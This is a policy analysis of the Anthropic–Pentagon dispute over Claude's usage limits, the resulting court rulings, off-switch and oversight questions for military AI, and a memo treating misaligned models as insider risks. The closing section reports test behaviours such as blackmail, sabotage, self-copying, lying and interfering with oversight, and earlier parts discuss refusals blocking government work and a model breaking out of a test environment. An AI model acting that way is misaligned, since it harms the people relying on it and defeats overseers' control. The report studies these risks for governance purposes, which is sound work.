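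The dispute began in autumn 2025 during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses" (or "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon's main concern was who may set the limits, which is a separate question from whether lawfulness is an adequate limit. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's worries "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

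Two episodes had added to the distrust. Emil Michael of the Pentagon said Anthropic's leaders had offered at a December meeting to make exceptions to the red lines if the department asked for authorisation in real time. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site.

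Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin noted that Michael had identified no attempt to stop it. The Pentagon's unease is still understandable. Even a supplier that cannot change or stop a running model can worry its customer by asking questions, because the customer depends on it for the next version.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the company is a danger and using the Act implies that it is indispensable.

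Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The same day, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

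### Designations under two statutes

Hegseth acted under two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
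| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Challenges under § 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in Lin's court on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures later that month. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war.

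### The August ruling for Anthropic

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. The record did not describe any technical means of doing this. By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely abandoned the backdoor argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

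That left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition of a risk. In her view, the government's conduct did not suggest a real fear of sabotage, because officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing sensitive uses of its Mythos model. She cancelled the designation and permanently blocked the measures, as Techdirt's *Supply chain risk stories* reported. She said the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

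Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. His argument applies whenever a supplier keeps some influence over what the model will do, even if there is no hidden backdoor. A similar argument succeeded in Washington a month later.

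### Majority and dissent in the D.C. Circuit

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He relied on three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the argument over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

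Katsas considered these facts enough because, on his reading, a company's conduct can make it a supply-chain risk under § 4713 even without a bad motive. He read "manipulate" as arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

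Anthropic answered that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The majority therefore treated the ability to shape future versions as a form of control over the customer. This argument has some merit, because an agency that wants current models has to keep going back to the developer.

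However, the same reasoning applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. It may apply even more strongly to OpenAI, which kept the right to update the classifiers around a running model and so has more immediate power over its operation than Anthropic had. The difference between the two companies was that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" in its contract.

Some of the evidence about refusals was also weak. In the best-documented case, in 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The case shows that a model made for the public can obstruct official work, but it is weak evidence about the version on military networks.

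The outcome depended largely on how far judges should defer to the executive. Reuters quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks. It accepted a complete exclusion because reviewing every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. It also found that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond after the exclusion, and that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

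Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so in her view it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. She also argued from the law's history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and insisted on them in negotiations. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

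Each side has a good textual point. "Any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", so § 4713 can apply to an American company with no hostile ties. However, the neighbouring words support Henderson's reading of which acts count. If both points are right, Anthropic could in principle have been a supply-chain risk, but only if it had acted deceptively, and the public record contains no evidence that it did.

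The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They are harder to reconcile on motive, since Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit did not. This may be partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went well beyond removing Claude from military systems.

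### Appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based his prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

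Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that Lin's March injunction in the California case had also gone to an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, in April. Anthropic's victory in California will not bring Claude back onto the Pentagon's networks unless a court overturns the § 4713 designation or the Pentagon withdraws it.

### The clause against disabling fielded systems

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump made part of the Pentagon's position general policy in a national security memorandum that he signed on 5 June 2026. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, section 2(c) requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system already in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies enforce this through their contracts, which they can terminate if a company does not comply.

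The clause changes little on an air-gapped network. Claude Gov probably met the requirement already, since Anthropic could not reach the model after delivery. The clause would therefore not have settled the Anthropic dispute, which was about permitted uses. Another part of the memorandum covers those uses by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

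The clause matters much more in a cloud where the developer runs the safeguards. Suppose OpenAI, which kept control of its safety stack, found that users could bypass a classifier and installed a stricter one that also blocked some requests commanders relied on. The government could call this a material modification or a degradation of the system. OpenAI would then need the government's approval for a change that enforced OpenAI's own red lines. OpenAI's account of its agreement predates the memorandum and does not resolve this conflict.

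A routine security fix would probably not be "material", but a new filter that blocked questions about targeting probably would be. Many changes fall between these two, and a developer might consider them maintenance while a commander might consider them interference. Requiring approval could also delay an urgent repair if no official with the necessary clearance and technical knowledge was available to give it.

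The clause does not forbid off switches. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the memorandum expects a system to be controllable and "severable the moment it goes wrong". The government is supposed to control the switch, so an emergency stop depends on officials noticing a problem and being willing to act.

### The dilemma of the off switch

A developer that can shut down a model because it is giving commanders false reports can also shut it down because the developer's executives oppose a war.

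The safety case for letting developers change, restrict or stop a model after delivery is that they may learn of a fault first. A developer sees how the same model behaves for thousands of other customers and can run tests that an agency cannot. If a model had learned to hide errors from its users, the officials who relied on it might be the last to notice. The developer could warn them, but that would help only if they believed the warning and acted in time.

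The democratic argument against giving a developer a shutdown switch is that voters can remove the government but not a company's executives. Amodei accepts much of this, writing in his public refusal that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The switch is also a security risk, because an enemy who stole the developer's credentials could use it at the start of a war. Even a justified shutdown could kill people if soldiers were relying on the system and had no replacement.

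If only the government can stop a model, the official with that power could be the one using the model unlawfully, and would have a strong motive not to stop it. An elected government also acts through ministers, commanders and contractors, some of whom may go against the wishes of those above them. Courts and legislatures can check such people, but they usually learn of secret programmes late.

The power to stop supplying a model is much weaker than the power to shut it down suddenly and remotely. A company that declines to renew a contract or train another version gives its customer time to find a substitute. Anthropic was in this position and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, though the Pentagon treated the two powers as closely related.

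A duty to warn is a more promising compromise than giving the developer and the government shared control over shutdown. If shutdown required the consent of both, either could keep a dangerous model running, and if either could order it alone, the developer would regain its veto. Under a duty to warn, the developer would have to report a serious fault to a named official, who would have to suspend the model or give written reasons for keeping it, with a copy to an inspector or congressional committee. The government would keep the final decision, but there would be a record of any warning it ignored.

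A law could also define a few technical emergencies in which the developer may act first, such as strong evidence that a model is evading its users' control. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits on national-security uses of AI, and Congress could define these emergencies too. Such an emergency would be hard to prove. On an air-gapped network, the developer might have no logs to support its claim, while the agency might have the logs but lack the expertise to interpret them.

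### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A 2025 case shows how a supplier can withdraw services after delivery, although it involved cloud storage and AI services, not a frontier model in a weapons system. That August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

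Microsoft was able to withdraw particular services from one unit while continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel. No public account describes an operation that failed because of the withdrawal.

Microsoft was much less able to see what its customer was doing, even though it ran the cloud. A review it published in May had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It began a second review only after the press reports, and said it relied on its own business records because it would not read the customer's content. A company that hosts a service has the technical means to look, but confidentiality promises may stop it from doing so. Whether OpenAI can verify compliance, as it claims, therefore depends on what its cleared staff are allowed to read as well as where the model runs.

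The withdrawal also came late, with Smith announcing it about seven weeks after the first story. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of that story, and that sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could refuse to take part, but it could not end the surveillance programme. This weakens the fear that a supplier can overrule a government, at least where the government can find a substitute before the cut-off. A government would not have time to do that if a model stopped without warning in the middle of an operation.

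Section 2(c) would prevent an American supplier from disabling a US agency's fielded system in this way without approval, but it gives foreign governments no such protection. An allied army that uses an American model in a developer-run cloud could lose access to the model through the company's own decision or through a US government order, as with the export controls in June.

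## Who can see what the models do, and which rules apply

Other people may still be able to see how an agency uses a model when its developer no longer can. Scrutiny means that someone other than the user can see what a model does and object. Public scrutiny comes from the press, independent researchers and voters. Institutional scrutiny comes from people whose office gives them a right to inspect government activity, such as members of Congress, inspectors general, auditors and military testers.

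Institutions can scrutinise a secret programme closely even when the public sees little of it. An auditor with a clearance can question the officials who run a classified system, and a congressional committee can threaten its budget. No elected body has the same standing access to what a developer does with its models inside the company. If the government's overseers did their job well, classified use might worry people less than developers' internal use.

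### The released contracts

Much of what the public knows about the terms of the Pentagon's AI deals comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit by The Intercept. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the outlet obtained more than 400 pages on the contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The pages cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, and many are heavily redacted. The Pentagon added items to its purchases as the work expanded, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

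The readable parts describe a closer relationship than an ordinary software purchase. The Pentagon briefs the companies on missions and threats and may also tell them its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, report on how well their models perform and predict where the technology is heading. Their engineers and policy experts join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined situation. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible deployment.

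This exchange may help safety, since a supplier that understands the missions can warn of tasks its model handles badly. But it also means that companies advise the customer on how much of their product to use, and one of them teaches the customer what responsible use is. An adviser with no stake in the sale might give different advice.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which took its models onto classified networks, also allows the company to embed engineers with military users, including at the combatant commands that run operations. These engineers may see more of how staff use the models than anyone else outside the government. However, their job is to help staff use the system, and secrecy rules limit what they can disclose.

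The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The heading shows that the parties agreed on something about oversight, but the section could equally cover what OpenAI may check or what the Pentagon may check about OpenAI. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section. That is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because OpenAI's section appeared only in an agreement on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other two companies' agreements on those networks.

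Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's red lines are also written into its signed agreement. Both could be right, since the limits may be in the contract but the released pages don't show how they would be enforced.

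### Other ways the public finds out

Formal requests often produce less than this. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid the software company Ask Sage $109,490 for work that a December 2023 procurement record called a "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". 404 Media requested the related documents, and its *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that the laboratory sent page after page that was entirely blacked out. The outlet noted that parts of the military withhold such details even when the work is unclassified and anyone can use the models.

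Disputes and leaks have revealed more. Judge Lin's description of how Claude runs on Pentagon networks is public only because Anthropic sued. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". That phrase is hard to reconcile with Defense One's conclusion that Claude did not directly recommend targets. Readers can't resolve the disagreement because the relevant records are secret.

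On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were also working on secret safety measures. The companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, and lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc". The White House had finalised its undisclosed framework for testing new models two days earlier, and it is unclear whether the secret measures were part of it.

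Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a description of exactly how a model broke out of its test environment could help someone repeat the breakout. That reasoning does not apply to the rules on who must act when a model misbehaves, or what standard it must meet before an agency may use it. If those rules are secret too, voters cannot judge whether the arrangement protects them or mainly the contracts.

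The Pentagon's pilot of AI-managed classification could give researchers and reporters more to work with if it speeds up declassification, or even less if it automatically over-classifies information. DefenseScoop reported that the order behind the pilot faulted outdated procedures for both classifying and declassifying information.

### Weapons testing after the 2025 cuts

An operational test checks whether a system works when the people who will use it in combat operate it, which testers cannot determine in a laboratory. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests, and its job is to report whether weapons work, independently of the service that bought them.

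In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He argued that the office was doing redundant work that no law required, which slowed the delivery of weapons. The watchdog group POGO calculated in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the order removed more than half the staff. The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had supplied expertise its employees lacked.

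The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office had also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, for several reasons.

Classified programmes are a particular weak point. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the testing office to oversee them, and whether it needs more secure workspace to do so. The office's legal duty covers major acquisition programmes, which are mostly those above certain cost thresholds. The frontier AI contracts of 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, so they probably fall below those thresholds. A language model could therefore enter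 a classified mission system without the office examining it, unless the office tested it as part of a larger system.

### Auditors and the Pentagon's AI office

The CDAO, the office that awarded the 2025 contracts, is mainly responsible for the safety of the Pentagon's AI. It writes "Responsible AI" guidance, which the armed services and defence agencies are supposed to implement.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division in charge of this work had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to hire more staff while it was being restructured, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of the 64 tasks that a 2022 plan set for putting Responsible AI into practice, 29 were unfinished in April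 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 audit behind these figures, reports 378 known AI uses across the department, or 126 for each of the division's three employees. Officials believed the true total was higher. A list of a few hundred use cases also cannot show what each of the many thousands of agents on GenAI.mil does.

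The AI office is not very independent either. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who is also responsible for spreading frontier models through the department and who led its dispute with Anthropic. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust, with testing and monitoring as means to that end. Under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, Responsible AI also includes the demand for models without restrictive usage policies.

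GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each:

- Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles.
- Four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output after deployment, while the other seven said someone would.

All ten had taken at least one step towards governing their system. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Most answers also date from the summer of 2025, before ChatGPT and Grok reached classified networks, so they are better evidence of the department's habits than of its newest models.

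Audits sometimes lead to fixes. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two founding documents for the AI office were still drafts in June 2024, which left the office's role unclear. GAO's 2026 audit cites a directive that charters the office, so the department has apparently fixed at least part of that problem. The department also agreed to GAO's two new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had completed neither in October.

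Government use of AI gets more outside scrutiny than developers' internal use in some ways and less in others. No AI company has to let public auditors count its unfilled safety jobs and publish the result. But GAO studied staffing, plans and officials' answers, while METR read the raw reasoning of models inside four companies. Nobody has published anything similar about a model on a classified network. As far as the public can tell, voluntary scrutiny of internal use has gone deeper than official scrutiny of government use in checking whether models behave as their users intend.

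### What Congress learns

Congress can get information that the public cannot. GAO briefed the staff of four defence committees on the testing cuts in May 2026, a month before it published anything about them. Senator Mark Warner got his disputed account of what Mythos did to classified systems from the head of the NSA, but outsiders cannot check whether he correctly understood what he was told. Oversight in secret depends on a few people who may lack the technical background to question what they hear.

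Lawmakers do not always use their questions to urge caution. In March, Senator Jim Banks requested a briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans for an AI steering committee and suggested a focus on competition with China. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the letter, arguing that sustained interest from even one member of Congress could keep the committee from losing momentum.

A new order may make it harder to get answers from the companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, President Trump directed all federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege, a president's claimed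 right to keep some internal deliberations confidential. Subcontractors have the same duties.

If a committee asked Google for its emails about loosening a safety filter at the Pentagon's request, the order would require Google to alert the White House, and officials could tell it to withhold some of the emails. The committee could contest the privilege claim, but the dispute could outlast the programme under investigation. The order matters a great deal for classified deployments because several companies share each one, and the most useful records may belong to a developer, an integrator or a cloud provider.

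Congress also relies on reports that the department writes about itself, including the ones that Michael said staff now draft with AI. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) says a second official, deputy assistant secretary Jacob Glassman, promoted the practice. This may be harmless for a routine report, but when the subject is an AI programme, a model helps write the report that its own overseers depend on. A short-staffed office may not check the draft closely.

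### What Memorandum 25 required

Most of the rules come from presidents, because Congress has passed few laws on the government's use of AI. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes it as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

An accompanying framework contained the detailed rules. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it banned certain uses, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. An agency that wanted a model to help with surveillance, for example, would first have checked whether the use was banned. If it was not, the agency would have determined whether it was high-impact and followed the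 practices for that category.

The framework let overseers, such as an inspector general, check whether an agency had put a system in the right category and done the required work. But agencies may not have applied it strictly. It was formally in force when the Pentagon signed the 2025 contracts, launched GenAI.mil and announced its eight classified agreements, and it did not visibly slow any of them.

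### What replaced it

Trump rescinded Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and reliance on single suppliers. It directs agencies to give national-security staff broad access to the most advanced frontier models "without delay", and to adapt commercial or open-source models where they can.

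Memorandum 11 also requires agencies to test their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies may not use it to censor speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for obeying these rules. The definition of controllability is good because it requires the ability both to monitor a system and to correct it.

The memorandum sets out no procedure and no list of banned or high-impact uses. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that it gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights. EPIC also criticises its reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to non-citizens in the United States. A supporter could answer that a president need not repeat existing law, which already binds every agency. This argument holds for conduct that is already illegal, such as unlawful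 surveillance, but is weaker for lawful uses that are too unreliable, where a duty to assess risks beforehand would help.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from failures and attacks, but its public text does not use the term anywhere else or require agencies to report incidents to anyone. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may use the term.

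The contract provision has more force. Agencies must terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may do so "for default", which means the contractor is at fault, or "for convenience", which doesn't imply fault. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress.

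Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, read this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intention, given the dispute with Anthropic, but the wording is less clear. The policy section contains the clause against disabling fielded systems but does not mention usage policies. A company could argue that a contract term does not block or disable anything by itself. It would have to persuade the agency that decides whether to keep it as a supplier, and the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

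### The deadlines and Directive 3000.09

The old rules ended the day Trump signed, but the new ones were not due until months later. Some of the work was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and some within 120 days, by 3 October.

| Task | Due | Could outsiders see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Yes, if the Pentagon publishes it as it did in 2023 |
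| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Possibly |
| Classified annex | 3 September | No |
| Plan for secure computing and an AI test range | 3 September | Possibly |
| Joint strategy on AI risk and basic security practices | 3 October | After White House review |
| Standard methods for testing national-security AI | 3 October | After White House review, "where appropriate" |

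The governance policy matters most for language models because it could restore some of what the framework had required. It must include reporting requirements and match the rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate. It is unclear whether the agencies finished it, or most of the other tasks, on time. Until it takes effect, the agencies have general principles instead of the earlier categories.

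The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires officials to review certain lethal systems before the military fields them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to name any weapon in connection with this process, so the public had little basis for judging the reviews, even if they worked.

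No updated version had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The delay may be a good sign if officials are using the time for analysis. Senator Gallego (2026) had questioned whether 90 days was enough to study the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, hoping that a host country would then restrict American bases or overflights.

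His question about recommendations is directly relevant to frontier models. A drone that picks its own target is clearly a weapon system, but a language model that helps staff plan a strike is less directly involved in the attack, so the directive may not apply to it at all, even if commanders nearly always accept its advice. An update could close this gap by covering software that shapes a decision to use force, or could leave such software to the governance policy.

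Meanwhile the Pentagon is reorganising around autonomous weapons without waiting for the new text. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to name the command's first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by October. Officials intended to consult Congress on its powers by the end of December, but they wrote in the memo that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress passed no legislation.

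### Bills in Congress

A statute would last longer than a directive, which the secretary can rewrite, or a memorandum, which the next president can cancel. The main attempt to pass one in 2026 was through the annual defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. It linked the new interest in such rules to unease over the administration's changes to Pentagon policy.

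The House version, which a committee approved the day Trump signed Memorandum 11, is weaker. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate bill, but lets the department decide most of them. Supporters of this approach can reasonably say that the technology changes faster than Congress legislates, but the department would keep writing the rules for its own conduct. When the association wrote, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive negotiations between the two chambers.

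GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier audit recommendations on AI, a smaller step that lawmakers could take without settling their disputes over autonomous weapons.

### State and European laws when the customer is a defence agency

The laws that bind developers still generally apply when the customer is a military. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a public report on a new frontier model even if it goes to the Pentagon, but both laws exclude lawful federal activity, which removes much of what the report might have covered.

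Kwon and Casper point out that under both laws the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. If a company trains a government version of an existing model to refuse less on classified work, it may conclude that the change is too small to count. The public would then have a report on only the commercial version.

The two state laws treat a developer's own use and supply to a US defence agency differently:

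| Duty | Developer's own use | Supply to a defence agency |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from that use | Yes | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | Yes | Unclear, and only if the developer hears of it |
| Let a regulator verify the information | No | No |

So neither setting has strong oversight under these laws, but a regular confidential report covers internal use and not government use. SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An OpenAI engineer embedded at a military command to help users might not qualify, and the protection would not permit anyone to disclose classified information.

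In Europe, the AI Act's military exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its customer, so NATO's use of a model should not remove OpenAI's duties if it also sells that model to European businesses. A model built only for defence would probably be exempt from the Act altogether. A developer's internal use of its own model is more likely to be covered, because Kwon and Casper read the Act's phrase "for own use" as one that can include it.

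The incident-reporting duties in these laws would reveal little about a failure on a classified network. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the model ran on an air-gapped network, the developer might never learn of the failure. If it did, it would first have to decide whether the failure arose from lawful federal activity, and then find a way to describe it to state officials who may not be cleared to hear the details.

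## A misaligned model as an insider

Government officials use the term "insider risk" for the chance that someone with a security clearance will cause harm, either deliberately, through leaks, theft or sabotage, or by accident, such as by sending a secret file to the wrong address. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memorandum by Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that agencies should treat AI models as insiders too. Most proposals for governing frontier AI start with the developer, but this one starts with the organisation that uses the model and the rules it already applies to people.

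### The memorandum's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An insider has authorised access and may use it to do harm, knowingly or not.
2. Models in government now have such access.
3. Models can take misaligned actions that would damage national security, and may try to hide them.
4. Insider-risk programmes apply mostly to persons.
5. Misaligned models therefore fall into a gap in those programmes.

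The first premise comes from official definitions. A 2012 US government policy covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so a model would count as an insider even if it had no intentions. This definition may be too broad for the argument, because it would also cover a badly written database program that has authorised access and loses data, and nobody treats such a program as an insider. An agent differs from that program because it chooses its own steps, so testers cannot list in advance everything it might do with its access. The comparison with an employee therefore fits agents better than it fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

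The memorandum supports the second premise with the models on classified networks, the agents on GenAI.mil and the National Security Agency's search for software weaknesses. It counts a "special understanding" of an organisation as a form of access, so an agent that maps an agency's weak points gains access even if its permissions do not change. The premise is well supported for access to information. But the memorandum also refers to models with "access and authorities comparable to cleared personnel", and the public record contains little evidence that models have comparable authority.

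The third premise rests on tests in which models behaved in ways that officials would recognise from cases involving human insiders. The memorandum matches each behaviour to an official category, and the last column below adds what a model would need to do it.

| Behaviour in tests | Official category | What the model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly reporting its users to others | Leak | A channel to someone without clearance |
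| Blackmail | Leak | Damaging information and a way to send messages |
| Sabotage | Virtual sabotage or cyber threat | Permission to change files, code or settings |
| Copying itself elsewhere | Cyber threat or theft | Access to its own weights and a place to run |

Any of these would be worse if the model also covertly obtained tools that were off limits, lied about its actions or interfered with oversight, as models have done in tests.

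The fourth premise is a claim about legal texts. A 2017 defence law and the Pentagon's insider-threat instruction refer to "a person", and the rules for contractors define insiders as personnel. The memorandum concedes that some frameworks use broader words. Memorandum 11 also requires agencies to be able to monitor and correct their AI, but no public procedure establishes who opens an inquiry or suspends the model when it misbehaves. This gap is narrower than the one the memorandum describes, but it still matters because inquiries and suspensions are easy to neglect if nobody is responsible for them.

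### How far the comparison with people holds

The memorandum calls the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This is a fair description of the damage, since a leaked list of spies does the same harm whether a person or a model leaked it. But the comparison is little help with prevention, because agencies screen and investigate people using facts that have no equivalent in a model.

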